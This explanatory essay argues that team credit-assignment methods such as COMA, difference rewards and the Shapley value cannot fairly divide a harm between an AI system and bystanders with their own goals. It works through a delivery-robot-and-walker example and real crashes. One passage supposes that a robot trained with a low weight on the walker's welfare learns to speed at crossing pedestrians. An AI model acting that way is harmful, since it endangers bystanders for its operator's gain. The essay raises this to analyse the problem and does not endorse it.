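# Why team credit-assignment methods fail to attribute harms involving people with their own goals and unseen actions

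## Dividing a harm between an AI system and the people around it

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each program contributed to a joint result, and researchers developed methods for it to train teams. Two of the best known are COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a training method from 2017, and the Shapley value, an older rule from game theory for sharing out a total. Both produce a number for each participant, which raises the question of whether they could also divide a harm, such as an injury to a pedestrian, between an AI system and the people nearby. Those people are bystanders, meaning that they share the environment with the system and affect or suffer what happens there, but are not part of its team or its training.

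### Agents, policies and equilibria

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a program or a person. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, or the probability that it takes each action. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting, and a learning agent adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. When several agents act at once, their combined actions are called the joint action, and the outcome usually depends on every agent's action.

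*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) gives the standard picture of teamwork. At every step, each agent chooses an action based only on its own observations, the state of the world changes, and the team receives one joint reward. This shared reward makes the problem cooperative, because a good result for one agent is a good result for all, even if they see different things and do different jobs. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (Saleh Abadi and Soh, 2025) distinguishes cooperative tasks from competitive ones, where the agents' rewards oppose one another, and mixed ones, where their interests partly overlap. Sharing a street is a mixed task, because a pedestrian and a delivery company would both prefer that nobody got hurt but may disagree about who should wait.

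When agents have different rewards, there is no single score for all of them to maximise, so game theory uses best responses and equilibria instead. A best response is the action that best serves an agent's own goals, given what the others do. An equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. For example, driving on the right is an equilibrium in a country where everybody else drives on the right. In an equilibrium, no agent can do better for itself by changing its policy alone, but the outcome need not be good or fair.

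### What credit assignment was built for

Suppose that five units in a video game win a battle and the game returns a single reward of plus one. If every unit learns from that reward, a unit that stood in a corner throughout the battle learns to do so again. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), which introduced COMA, explains that joint actions in a cooperative task typically generate only a global reward, from which an agent cannot easily deduce its own contribution. The other agents are also trying different actions as they learn, which makes each agent's learning signal noisy, and the noise gets worse as the team grows. Giving each unit its own reward may not solve the problem, because such rewards often fail to encourage an agent to make sacrifices for the greater good. COMA instead compares the action an agent took with its alternatives,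 while holding everyone else's action fixed. Foerster and colleagues tested it on a version of the strategy game StarCraft in which each unit saw only a small part of the battlefield, and it performed significantly better on average than comparable methods.

The score here is only a means of improving the team's play, so the third unit's 0.4 is a good score if the team plays better after training on it, whether or not the unit deserved it.

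The same holds for the newest use of these methods, training teams of language models. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls this an active frontier and lists among its open questions whether an agent should get credit for sending a useful message. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures a message's value by rewinding the run to the point where an agent wrote it, substituting another message, letting the rest of the team finish, and comparing the final rewards. On a team of two, with four reruns for each alternative, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a more thorough reference, compared with 0.29 for a model that only predicted each message's value. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) applies Shapley credit to an audit task in which language models look for contradictions. Under a common team reward, a member that made only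 wrong claims receives as much as the members that found the contradictions. Shapley credit splits a shared finding between the members that reported it and penalizes the member that made each wrong claim.

Counting a wrong claim against its author is meant to get the author to make fewer wrong claims in the next round, though it sounds much like blame.

### Attributing a harm

Attribution divides a harm that has already occurred among those whose conduct contributed to it. It would be worth doing even if none of them ever acted again.

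A recent accident shows who may be involved. At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn against a red light. According to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026), a city bus driver saw the robot approaching and braked sharply, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine people were injured. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reported that Starship's head of operations blamed bright advertising boards and traffic lights for disorienting the robot's sensors. The municipal transport company alleged that the robot left the scene. According to the case database The Machine Record, Starship replied that its telemetry placed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes.

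The robot, its operator, the driver and perhaps whoever lit the advertisement all contributed to what happened. Only the robot belonged to Starship's system. The driver worked for somebody else, had passengers to think of, and never agreed to pursue the robot's objectives. The people who suffered the loss had only been standing in a bus. In a team with a common reward, a bad result is equally bad for every member, so there is no need to identify who suffered the loss.

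Some researchers have already separated evaluating agents from training them. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) aims to evaluate what each agent contributed to a system's inefficiency, ideally in a fair and interpretable way, and not to help the agents learn. This aim adds requirements that someone training agents would have little reason to impose. One is that an agent should not receive more blame merely because the procedure is unsure what policies the agents followed. It is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who held that it is better for ten guilty persons to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The agents are still a cooperative team, however, and the paper divides among them the gap between the team's actual performance and the best it could have achieved.

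*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) covers agents with their own rewards. In one example, two autonomous vehicles approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first would have had a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and the second a 0.6 chance. The paper's method, which uses the Shapley value, assigns a responsibility of 0.64 to the first vehicle and 0.24 to the second. The first gets more because it had more power to prevent the crash. The figures add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because, even if both had braked, there was a 0.12 chance (0.2 times 0.6) that neither would stop.

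That missing 0.12 reflects the fact that any harm is a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula and gives the example of a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it, one in ten of all those treated, and the first kills none.

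A comparison of this kind needs a baseline. Richens and colleagues use a default action, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that with three treatments, each serving in turn as the baseline for another, B can be judged less harmful than A, and C less harmful than B, yet C more harmful than A. They recommend comparing expected outcomes instead, which always yields a consistent ranking. The example below avoids this inconsistency in the same way, by measuring every outcome as a risk on one scale, from one baseline.

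### A delivery robot and a walker

Pedestrian injuries have already led to litigation over delivery robots. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a woman alleges that one struck her repeatedly. A much simpler invented case is enough to test the credit-assignment methods.

A delivery robot drives either slow or fast in a lane beside a footpath. A walker either keeps to the path or takes a shortcut across the lane. One harm unit is one percentage point of risk that the walker is injured. The baseline is zero, when the robot drives slow and the walker keeps to the path. The shortcut is worth 4 units to the walker, so she would accept up to 4 extra percentage points of risk to take it. Driving fast is worth 3 units to the robot's operator, who bears none of the harm. The operator sets the robot's policy, so the operator's gains stand in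 for the robot's reward.

| Robot | Walker | Harm to the walker | Walker's gain minus harm | Operator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fast | path | 2 | −2 | 3 |
| slow | shortcut | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| fast | shortcut | 10 | −6 | 3 |

Speed alone adds 2 units of harm, and so does the shortcut alone. Together they add 10. The harm is hard to divide because 6 of those units arise only from the combination.

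The operator always prefers a fast robot, because it brings in 3 whatever the walker does and a slow one brings in nothing. If the robot is slow, the walker is 2 units better off taking the shortcut than the path. If she knows it is fast, she keeps to the path, where she loses 2 instead of the 6 she would lose on the shortcut. The only equilibrium is therefore a fast robot and a walker on the path, where she still bears 2 units of harm so that the operator can gain 3.

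The accident case is the bottom row, where the robot is fast and the walker takes the shortcut. It is not an equilibrium, because she would have kept to the path had she known the robot's speed. She may not have known it, so let *p* be her estimate of the probability that the robot is fast. The shortcut then gives her an expected 4 − 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 2 − 8*p*, and the path gives her −2*p*, so the shortcut is the better choice whenever *p* is below one third. A walker who has seen the robot move slowly on most mornings can therefore choose sensibly and still end up in the worst row. Suppose the robot hits her. The amount to divide between the robot and the walker is the 10 units of risk that their choices created.

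### What the team methods take for granted

COMA and the Shapley value both come with assumptions that suit a team in training. Four of them matter most here:

1. All the agents share one reward.
2. Every coalition, meaning any subset of the agents from none of them to all of them, has exactly one value.
3. Somebody has a record of what every agent did at each moment.
4. All the agents can train together, or run together in a simulator, before anyone puts them to use.

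COMA depends on the first, third and fourth assumptions. Foerster and colleagues give all the agents the same reward function and learn a centralised critic, which estimates future reward from everyone's actions and all the available information about the state. The agents need this critic only during training. Amato explains that designers may use any information in this central phase that the agents will lack later, including one another's policies. The Shapley value depends on the second assumption. It averages what an agent adds to each coalition it could join, so it needs a value for every coalition, which means four values for two agents and 1,024 for ten. Chen and colleagues have the strictest requirement for records. Their reruns are exact only if the trace of a run contains everything that affects what follows, and they offer no guarantee if something stays hidden. Saleh Abadi and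 Soh also require, among other conditions, that the set of agents stays fixed and the environment stays stable.

A fifth assumption, implicit in the calculation, is that the other agents would have acted the same whatever the AI system did. COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed at the moment it scores, and Triantafyllou and colleagues hold the other agents' policies fixed when they ask how much better one agent could have done. To score the robot's speed in the accident case, such a method replaces fast with slow but leaves the walker on the shortcut, so the harm falls from 10 to 2.

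## How COMA and Shapley methods score each member of a team

The difference reward, the simplest credit-assignment method and the one COMA developed from, scores the robot by that 8-unit fall in harm when a slow robot replaces the fast one. COMA gives the robot −4 if it drives fast half the time, and the Shapley value divides the 10 units of harm into two equal shares of 5. The scores differ because each method compares the accident with a different alternative.

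### Difference rewards

Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert worked on difference rewards at NASA to design large groups of learning agents. The designer has a "world utility", a number that rates the behaviour of the whole group, and must decide what number each agent should learn from. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* advises against using the world utility for this in large groups, because it has the same noise problem as any shared team reward.

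Their remedy is to subtract what the group would have scored if the agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, (u₋ᵢ, cᵢ))

Here r is the reward, s the state of the world, u the joint action, u₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except agent i, and cᵢ agent i's default action. In the accident case, the reward is minus the harm, and the natural defaults are a slow robot and a walker on the path. The robot's score is −10 − (−2) = −8. The walker's score is also −8, because 2 units of harm would remain if she stayed on the path and the robot was still fast. If the scores are read as shares of the harm, they add up to 16 units, but the total harm is 10. Each score includes the 2 units that the participant's choice adds alone and all 6 units that arise only from the combination of choices, so the 6 units are counted twice.

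Someone training a team can ignore the excess because they don't need to add up the scores. The subtracted term does not contain agent i's own action, so any change of action that raises Dᵢ raises the team's reward by the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early overview, calls a reward "factored" if it can rise only when the whole system benefits. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that when all agents share one payoff, replacing it with difference rewards does not change the equilibria in which no agent randomises. If the robot and the walker both cared only about avoiding harm, their only equilibrium would be a slow robot and a walker on the path, with or without the subtraction.

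The default action can even be arbitrary. Suppose the designer makes driving fast the robot's default. With the walker on the shortcut, driving fast now scores 0 instead of −8, and driving slow scores 8 instead of 0. The gap is still 8, so the robot learns the same behavior, but its share of the accident drops from 8 units to none.

Tumer and Wolpert tried the idea on a collection of faulty measuring devices. Each agent controlled one device and decided whether to include it in a set, with the goal of minimizing the set's average error. With 100 devices, agents that learned from the world utility struggled. The best results came from a variant called the "aristocrat utility", which subtracts the average result over the agent's possible actions instead of the result of one default action. With 1,000 devices, it beat a simple search by a factor of up to twenty.

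The formula shows most of the assumptions behind credit assignment. The reward r has no agent subscript because all agents share one reward. The other agents' actions, u₋ᵢ, appear on both sides of the minus sign, so the method needs a record of those actions and assumes they would stay the same whatever agent i did. The last term is the reward for something that never happened. Foerster and colleagues point out that computing it typically takes a simulator, with a separate simulation for each agent, and that a suitable default action is often hard to choose.

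### COMA

Nobody can reset StarCraft to an arbitrary moment and replay it from there, any more than one can do so with the real world. Foerster and colleagues therefore used the centralised critic, a neural network, to predict the results of actions that the units had not taken. For a state s and a joint action u, its output is Q(s, u), an estimate of the total reward the team will collect if it takes that joint action and then follows its current policies, with later rewards counting for less. The score of agent i's action is its advantage:

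Aᵢ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′ | τᵢ) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′))

The sum runs over all the actions u′ that agent i could have taken, and πᵢ(u′ | τᵢ) is the probability its policy gives to u′ after τᵢ, everything the agent has seen and done so far. The sum is the baseline, the team's expected result if agent i drew a new action from its policy while everyone else's actions stayed the same. This has the form of the aristocrat utility, with values from the critic.

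The accident case ends after one joint action, so Q is simply minus the harm. Suppose the robot's policy is to drive fast half the time and slow otherwise. With the walker on the shortcut, the baseline is ½ × (−10) + ½ × (−2) = −6. Driving fast therefore has an advantage of −10 − (−6) = −4, and driving slow would have had an advantage of −2 − (−6) = 4. The training step makes the robot less likely to drive fast.

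Subtracting a baseline that depends on the robot's own policy does not change what the robot learns on average. Let *q* be the probability that the robot drives fast. After each run, training adjusts *q* in proportion to the score multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with *q*. At *q* = ½, this rate is 2 for fast and −2 for slow. If the robot learns from Q directly, the product is −20 when it drives fast and 4 when it drives slow, which averages to −8. If it learns from the advantage, the product is −8 in both cases, so the average is the same but without the noise.

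The general proof takes one line. The baseline, b, does not depend on agent i's own action, so its expected contribution is

Σ πᵢ(u) ∇log πᵢ(u) × b = b × ∇Σ πᵢ(u) = b × ∇1 = 0

where ∇ stands for the rate of change as training adjusts the policy. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, and the rate of change of 1 is zero. Foerster and colleagues use this result to show that COMA, under the usual conditions for methods of its kind, converges to a policy that no small adjustment improves.

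The baseline matters much more if the score is used to measure a contribution to harm. For any *q*, the robot's advantage in the accident is −8 × (1 − *q*). A robot that drives fast one time in a hundred scores −7.92. A robot that always drives fast, as it does in the equilibrium of this example, scores 0 because the accident is no worse than its average behaviour. This is useful in training because the adjustments shrink as a policy settles, which Foerster and colleagues give as a reason for COMA's stability. But if the score were used to divide the harm, it would assign none to the robot that always drives fast and some to the robot that rarely does.

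COMA's formula relies on the assumptions in much the same places: Q has no label for the agent, its inputs include everyone's actions, and u₋ᵢ is the same in both terms. COMA assumes joint training because its critic learns from runs of the whole team under its current policies. The proof also requires each agent to choose independently of the others at any one moment, given what it has seen. The walker is harder to score because the formula needs her πᵢ too. An artificial agent's policy network gives the probability of each action, but somebody would have to guess how often the walker takes the shortcut.

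COMA was a clear advance in 2017. Foerster and colleagues trained it 35 times on each of four StarCraft battles. The team's reward was the damage it inflicted minus half the damage it took, plus bonuses for killing enemy units and winning. The table gives the average percentage of battles won when each unit had a limited view.

| Battle | COMA | Central critic, ordinary baseline | Independent learners (better of two) | Hand-written rule |
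|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

The ordinary baseline averages over all agents' actions, so the gap between the first two columns of figures measures how much a separate baseline for each agent helped, which was between 4 and 10 percentage points. In the last battle, a simple rule of running into range and attacking one enemy at a time still beat every learned policy on average.

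The enemy units in these battles worked against the team. StarCraft's built-in program controlled them by fixed rules, and the researchers treated them as part of the environment and scored only the allied units. Foerster and colleagues describe the task as fully cooperative, and they expect learning to take place in a simulator or a laboratory, where agents can communicate freely. They did not design COMA to divide blame for an injury between a robot and a pedestrian, so if its scores do that poorly, the method has failed to transfer to a new use but is not itself wrong.

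### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 to divide what a group earns among its members. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, and that each receives whatever its arrival adds. The amounts depend on the order of arrival, so Shapley averaged over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every coalition C that does not contain agent i. The total number of agents is n, and the number in the coalition is |C|. The first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before agent i, and the second is the value agent i adds by joining them. The characteristic function v is a table that gives every coalition exactly one value.

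For the accident, each entry in that table is the value when the coalition's members act as they did and everyone else takes the default action. The empty coalition has a value of 0, the robot alone 2, the walker alone 2, and both together 10. In half the orders, the robot joins first and adds 2. In the other half, it joins after the walker and adds 8. Its Shapley value is ½ × 2 + ½ × 8 = 5, and the same calculation gives the walker 5.

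Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total, as 5 and 5 do here. The null-player axiom gives zero to anyone whose presence never changes the value of any coalition, so a man reading on a nearby bench gets no share of the accident. Linearity means that if a harm has two parts, such as an injury and a broken phone, scoring the parts separately and adding the results gives the same answer as scoring the whole. Symmetry requires equal scores for agents who add the same amount to every coalition they could join, so the robot and the walker tie. The walker suffers the whole injury and the robot's operator gains 3 units from the speed, but v includes neither fact, so they don't affect the scores.

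The 8 in the robot's average is its difference reward. Garrido-Merchán proves that an agent's difference reward is always what it adds when it arrives last, and that the Shapley value averages this with what it adds at every other point. In his example, three agents together produce 14. Their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15, while their Shapley values are about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14.

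Difference rewards can also add up to too little. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) describes a method for scoring several answers that a language model produces to the same problem. If two answers follow the same correct line of reasoning, removing either one leaves the group's value unchanged, so a score based on removal gives neither any credit. The Shapley value divides the credit equally between them. Likewise, if each of two robots did enough alone to cause all 10 units of harm, removing either would change nothing. Their difference rewards would both be zero, and their Shapley values would be 5 each.

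Shapley values add up to the total harm, which makes them look much better suited to dividing it than COMA's scores, though scores that exceed the total can have a useful effect on incentives. The Shapley value also requires more information. Only one of the four values in the table, the 10, comes from the accident itself. The other three describe events that did not happen, so somebody must simulate or estimate them. Each value is a single number on a scale common to everyone, so the method assumes a shared reward. Working out any of the three also requires knowing what the coalition's members actually did and assuming that they would have done the same without the others. Finally, v must give every coalition exactly one value. The value for the walker alone is 2 only because a robot outside the coalition counts as a slow robot, and treating its absence differently would give other values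 and other shares.

### Shapley values in reinforcement learning

Shapley's original rule does not account for time or learning. Researchers began building it into multi-agent reinforcement learning around 2020 with SQDDPG. This algorithm trains a network to estimate what an agent adds to a coalition and averages the estimates over a sample of the orders in which agents could join. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2021) then developed a fuller theory in *SHAQ*.

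They call their setting a Markov convex game. The world moves from state to state as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but each coalition has its own reward and policy, and so its own value in each state. An agent's contribution to a coalition in a given state is the coalition's value with the agent minus its value without the agent, once the coalition's original members have chosen their best policies. Averaging this contribution over all the orders in which agents could join gives the Markov Shapley value.

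Computing the average directly would require a value for every coalition. SHAQ avoids this by using the efficiency axiom, which requires the agents' individual values to add up to the team's value. A single team reward can then train all of them at once, the way Q-learning, a standard method for one agent, trains a single value. The resulting shares are not always informative. When every agent takes its best action, a solution of Wang and colleagues' equations gives each agent an equal fraction of the team's value regardless of its role, which they describe as extremely fair.

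The word "convex" refers to a condition on the coalitions' values. For any two coalitions C and D,

v(C ∪ D) + v(C ∩ D) ≥ v(C) + v(D)

which amounts to saying that an agent never adds less to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. In a convex game, the whole group has no reason to split. To see why, take any joining order and any coalition that might leave. Each of its members joined a group at least as large as the one it would have joined had only the coalition's own members been present, so each received at least as much. Together they received at least what the coalition could produce on its own. Since this is true of every order, it is true of the average, which is the Shapley value. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving, and Wang and colleagues prove a version of this result for games that unfold over time.

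The condition is easy to break. In an example that Garrido-Merchán uses, two people each have a left glove, a third has a right glove, and only a pair has any value, which is 1. Someone with a left glove adds 1 by joining the owner of the right glove, but adds nothing if the other left glove is already there. The Shapley value gives each owner of a left glove one sixth and the owner of the right glove two thirds. The owner of the right glove and one owner of a left glove therefore receive five sixths together, but they could leave and make 1. Merging coalitions with no members in common never lowers their total value in this game, so the game meets the weaker condition that Wang and colleagues write down, but the guarantee needs the full condition, which also covers coalitions that share members.

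The accident meets neither condition. Counted as a reward, the robot's contribution is −2 if it arrives first and −8 if it arrives after the walker, so it adds less to the larger coalition. A division that neither would want to leave must give each at least −2, for a total of at least −4, but the total to divide is −10. The core is therefore empty, which means the two would have been better off apart. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring every coalition's reward to be zero or more. If the harm were entered as a positive number, the inequality would hold, since 10 is more than 2 + 2. But the guarantee would then be that nobody could get a larger share of the injury by leaving, which gives no one a reason to stay.

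The Shapley formula still works on a table of harms, and it still gives 5 and 5. But in the accident, there is no longer any assurance that the participants would accept the division.

### Recent descendants

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation these scores require or make training on them more stable. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides half of the team's value equally and the other half by Shapley value, which it estimates from stored records of past interactions. The paper compares this to a basic salary with a performance bonus. The equal half keeps agents learning even when the estimates of their contributions are poor. In simulated robot-control tasks, the method outperformed its competitors, especially where the agents had to coordinate closely.

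This mixture again gives the robot and the walker 5 units each. But if the man on the bench counts as a member of the group, he receives a third of the half that is split equally, about 1.67 units of a harm he had nothing to do with. The robot and the walker then get about 4.17 each. The same arithmetic undermines the paper's theorem that the mixture always lies in the core of a convex game. Two agents who can earn 10 without a third agent would receive only 8.33 between them under the mixture, so they would do better to leave.

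With language models, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes Shapley methods as often computationally prohibitive and uses less demanding baselines tailored to each agent's role. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that methods that rerun an altered system become computationally demanding and unstable in large language-based workflows.

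*Who Deserves the Reward?* (February 2026) describes SHARP, a method for training a team in which a planner divides a question into subtasks and workers complete them with tools such as web search. Each agent's reward combines the success of the whole team, a credit for its own contribution and a score for using its tools correctly. The paper presents the full Shapley formula for this credit but then replaces it with an approximation. A recorded run scores 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A worker's credit is that score minus the score of the same run with the worker masked out and the other agents and their interactions preserved.

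This is a difference reward in which absence is the default, so it corresponds to a single term of the Shapley sum. If an absent robot counts as a slow robot and an absent walker counts as a walker on the path, SHARP's formula gives the robot and the walker scores of 8 each for the accident. The credits need not add up to any particular total. The assumption that the others would have acted the same is also unusually explicit, since the masked run deliberately keeps their actions. According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a removal score of this general kind depends on the model that produced the alternative unless someone actually executes the altered run.

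SHARP's rule for the planner would be an even stranger way to divide blame. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, but any negative credit counts as zero. If every worker did damage, the planner that assigned the tasks would lose no credit. The design did work well for training. On four benchmarks of questions that require searching, SHARP improved the average score by 23.66 per cent over single-agent systems and by 14.05 per cent over other multi-agent ones. The proportion of workers that made the result worse fell from 5.48 to 4.40 per cent.

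Almost all of these methods assume that the designer controls every member of the team. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption, which brings it closer to the case of the robot and the walker. Its teams mix agents trained by the designer with others whose behaviour is unknown and may change between runs. The paper divides the team's value into a part from the trained agents alone and a part involving at least one untrained agent. In the accident, with harm counted as a positive amount, the robot's own part is 2 units and the part involving the walker is 8. Training with the Shapley axioms as constraints helped the agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners in simple simulated tasks and in StarCraft. However, the framework still treats the untrained agents as teammates, because one reward function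 rates the result for all of them and the theory assumes that separate groups never do worse by combining.

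## Why there is no team reward to divide when people have their own goals

The scoring formulas all start from one number for the whole group, which the designer chooses when training a team. When a robot and a walker have an accident on the street, nobody has chosen such a number, and the robot's operator and the walker are not both trying to raise any single quantity. Anyone scoring the accident has to choose one first, and different choices give very different scores.

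### Three totals for one accident

The Shapley shares of 5 and 5 count only harm and leave out what the two participants gained. An economist might prefer total welfare, which is the operator's gain of 3 from speed plus the walker's gain of 4 from the shortcut, minus the harm. If only the robot departs from its default, the total is 3 − 2 = 1. If only the walker does, it is 4 − 2 = 2, and if both do, it is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3. The robot adds 1 if its departure is counted first and −5 if it is counted second, so its average score is −2. The walker adds 2 or −4, so her average is −1.

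Doubling every number on the walker's own scale changes her gain minus her harm from 0, −2, 2 and −6 in the four rows of the original table to 0, −4, 4 and −12. The new numbers represent the same preferences, so she still takes the shortcut when she thinks the chance of a fast robot is below one third, and she would make the same choice in any other gamble. But the scores become −7 and −2.

| What the total counts | Neither | Robot only | Walker only | Both | Robot's score | Walker's score |
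|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm alone (higher is worse) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total welfare (lower is worse) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total welfare, walker's scale doubled | 0 | −1 | 4 | −9 | −7 | −2 |

The robot's share of the loss rises from a half to two thirds and then to seven ninths, although nothing about the accident has changed. The linearity axiom explains why. Let *w* be the weight on the walker's utility. The operator's gain of 3 comes only from the robot's choice, so all of it goes to the robot's score. The walker's utility divides into −5 for the robot and −1 for her. The scores are therefore 3 − 5*w* for the robot and −*w* for the walker.

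At a weight of one half, the robot gets a credit of 0.5 for the accident and the walker gets a debit of 0.5. These sum to zero, so the accident counts as no loss.

Difference rewards have the same problem. With the walker on the shortcut, the robot's difference reward for driving fast is 3 − 8*w*, which is positive whenever the weight *w* is below 3/8. COMA's score has the same sign. A robot trained with such a weight would learn to drive fast when someone is crossing in front of it.

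### Why the weight is a moral choice

The example measured the operator's gain in harm units, as though the operator and the walker already had a common scale. Measuring the walker's gain this way was reasonable, because her own choices show how much risk she would accept for the shortcut. But the operator bears none of the risk, so its own choices cannot show how many points of her risk its 3 units are worth. Somebody has to decide that, because even a perfect method for learning what people want from their behaviour would not settle it.

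Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a social ranking while meeting a short list of mild conditions, such as not letting one person dictate the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a case in which welfare scales replace the rankings. Differences on each person's scale are meaningful, but anyone's scale can be stretched or shifted separately without losing information. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains in this case. Adding up people's welfare is meaningful only if a unit of one person's welfare is comparable with a unit of another's.

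Giving everyone the same range, from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best, treats the operator's 3 units as equal to the walker's entire range of 8. In the accident, the operator rises from 0 to 1 and the walker falls from 0.75 to 0, so the accident counts as an overall gain of 0.25. The robot scores 0.375 and the walker −0.125. The encyclopedia raises a similar objection, that it may be unfair to treat a modest person content with cheap food as no better off than someone satisfied only by caviar.

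Shapley's 1953 paper, *A value for n-person games*, lists the assumptions it inherits, including that utility is "objective and transferable" and that games are "cooperative affairs". Transferable utility can pass from one player to another like cash, but an injury can't.

Shapley later proposed a repair in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967, reprinted 1988). Under his definition, an outcome counts as the value of a game only if some set of scaling factors makes it both equitable and efficient. The calculation therefore determines these factors rather than taking them as given. Shapley concedes that comparing utility between people is generally regarded as an unsound foundation, but defends it as something a theory of bargaining can derive. Aumann, in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, notes that John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem is a special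 case of this value.

Nash's solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without one. Doubling the walker's scale doubles every product, so the choice of agreement stays the same. Suppose that without an agreement the robot drives slow and the walker keeps to the path. Under the solution, the robot then drives fast on a quarter of mornings, with the walker on the path, and slow on the rest, with the walker on the shortcut. The operator averages 0.75 units and the walker 1. But if they would reach the equilibrium without an agreement, the operator already has 3, the most it can get, and concedes nothing. The moral choice is now which fallback to assume, rather than which weights to use. The solution also describes how the two might have shared the street, not how to divide an injury after it has happened.

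Designers who want a robot to take other people into account usually choose how much weight to give each person's reward. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) multiplies the expected reward of every other agent by a weight called a "caring coefficient". In one example, the shortest route to an exit crosses a garden, and its owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through. The trained agent crosses the garden when the owner's weight is 0 and goes around it when the weight is 1. When the weight is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to put up a fence, which also forces a third agent to take the longer route.

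In their experiment with a shared key, two agents each needed the only key to a factory, and the first agent learned while the second followed a fixed policy. With almost no weight on the second agent, the first left with the key, and the rewards were −24 for the first agent and −123 for the second. With a larger weight, still below 1, the first agent used the key and then returned it, and the rewards were −25 and −33. With a weight above 1, it let the second agent go first, and the rewards were −33 and −25. The last two results have the same total, −58, so only the weight determined which agent had to wait. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents' rewards may be on very different scales and that suitable weights may be hard to find.

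Once somebody has chosen the weights, giving everyone the shared total as their reward creates a new game. Garrido-Merchán shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would gain if they cooperated. If each player's reward becomes the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. He accepts that this may be good engineering but insists that designers report it as a change to the problem. In the street example, total welfare is highest when the robot drives slowly and the walker takes the shortcut. That outcome would be an equilibrium if everyone's reward were total welfare, but it isn't one under the real rewards, because the operator could gain 3 by speeding up.

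### When a contributor is also the victim

Choosing a total does not solve a second difficulty. The walker contributed to the accident, and she is also the person it injured.

Suppose the same two choices had injured a child standing nearby. The harm table would be identical, and the Shapley value would again give the robot and the walker 5 units each. But the walker's 5 would be harm she helped cause to someone else, whereas in the original accident it is half of her own injury. If the scores became debts, she would owe the child 5. In the original accident she would owe nobody, but the operator would compensate her for only half the harm she suffered.

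Contributions overlap in the same way in real investigations. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate safety practices, the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by the state. Such a list can help prevent similar deaths without assigning each party a share of this one. If all four contributions had been necessary for the death, the Shapley value would have assigned a quarter of it to each party, including the pedestrian.

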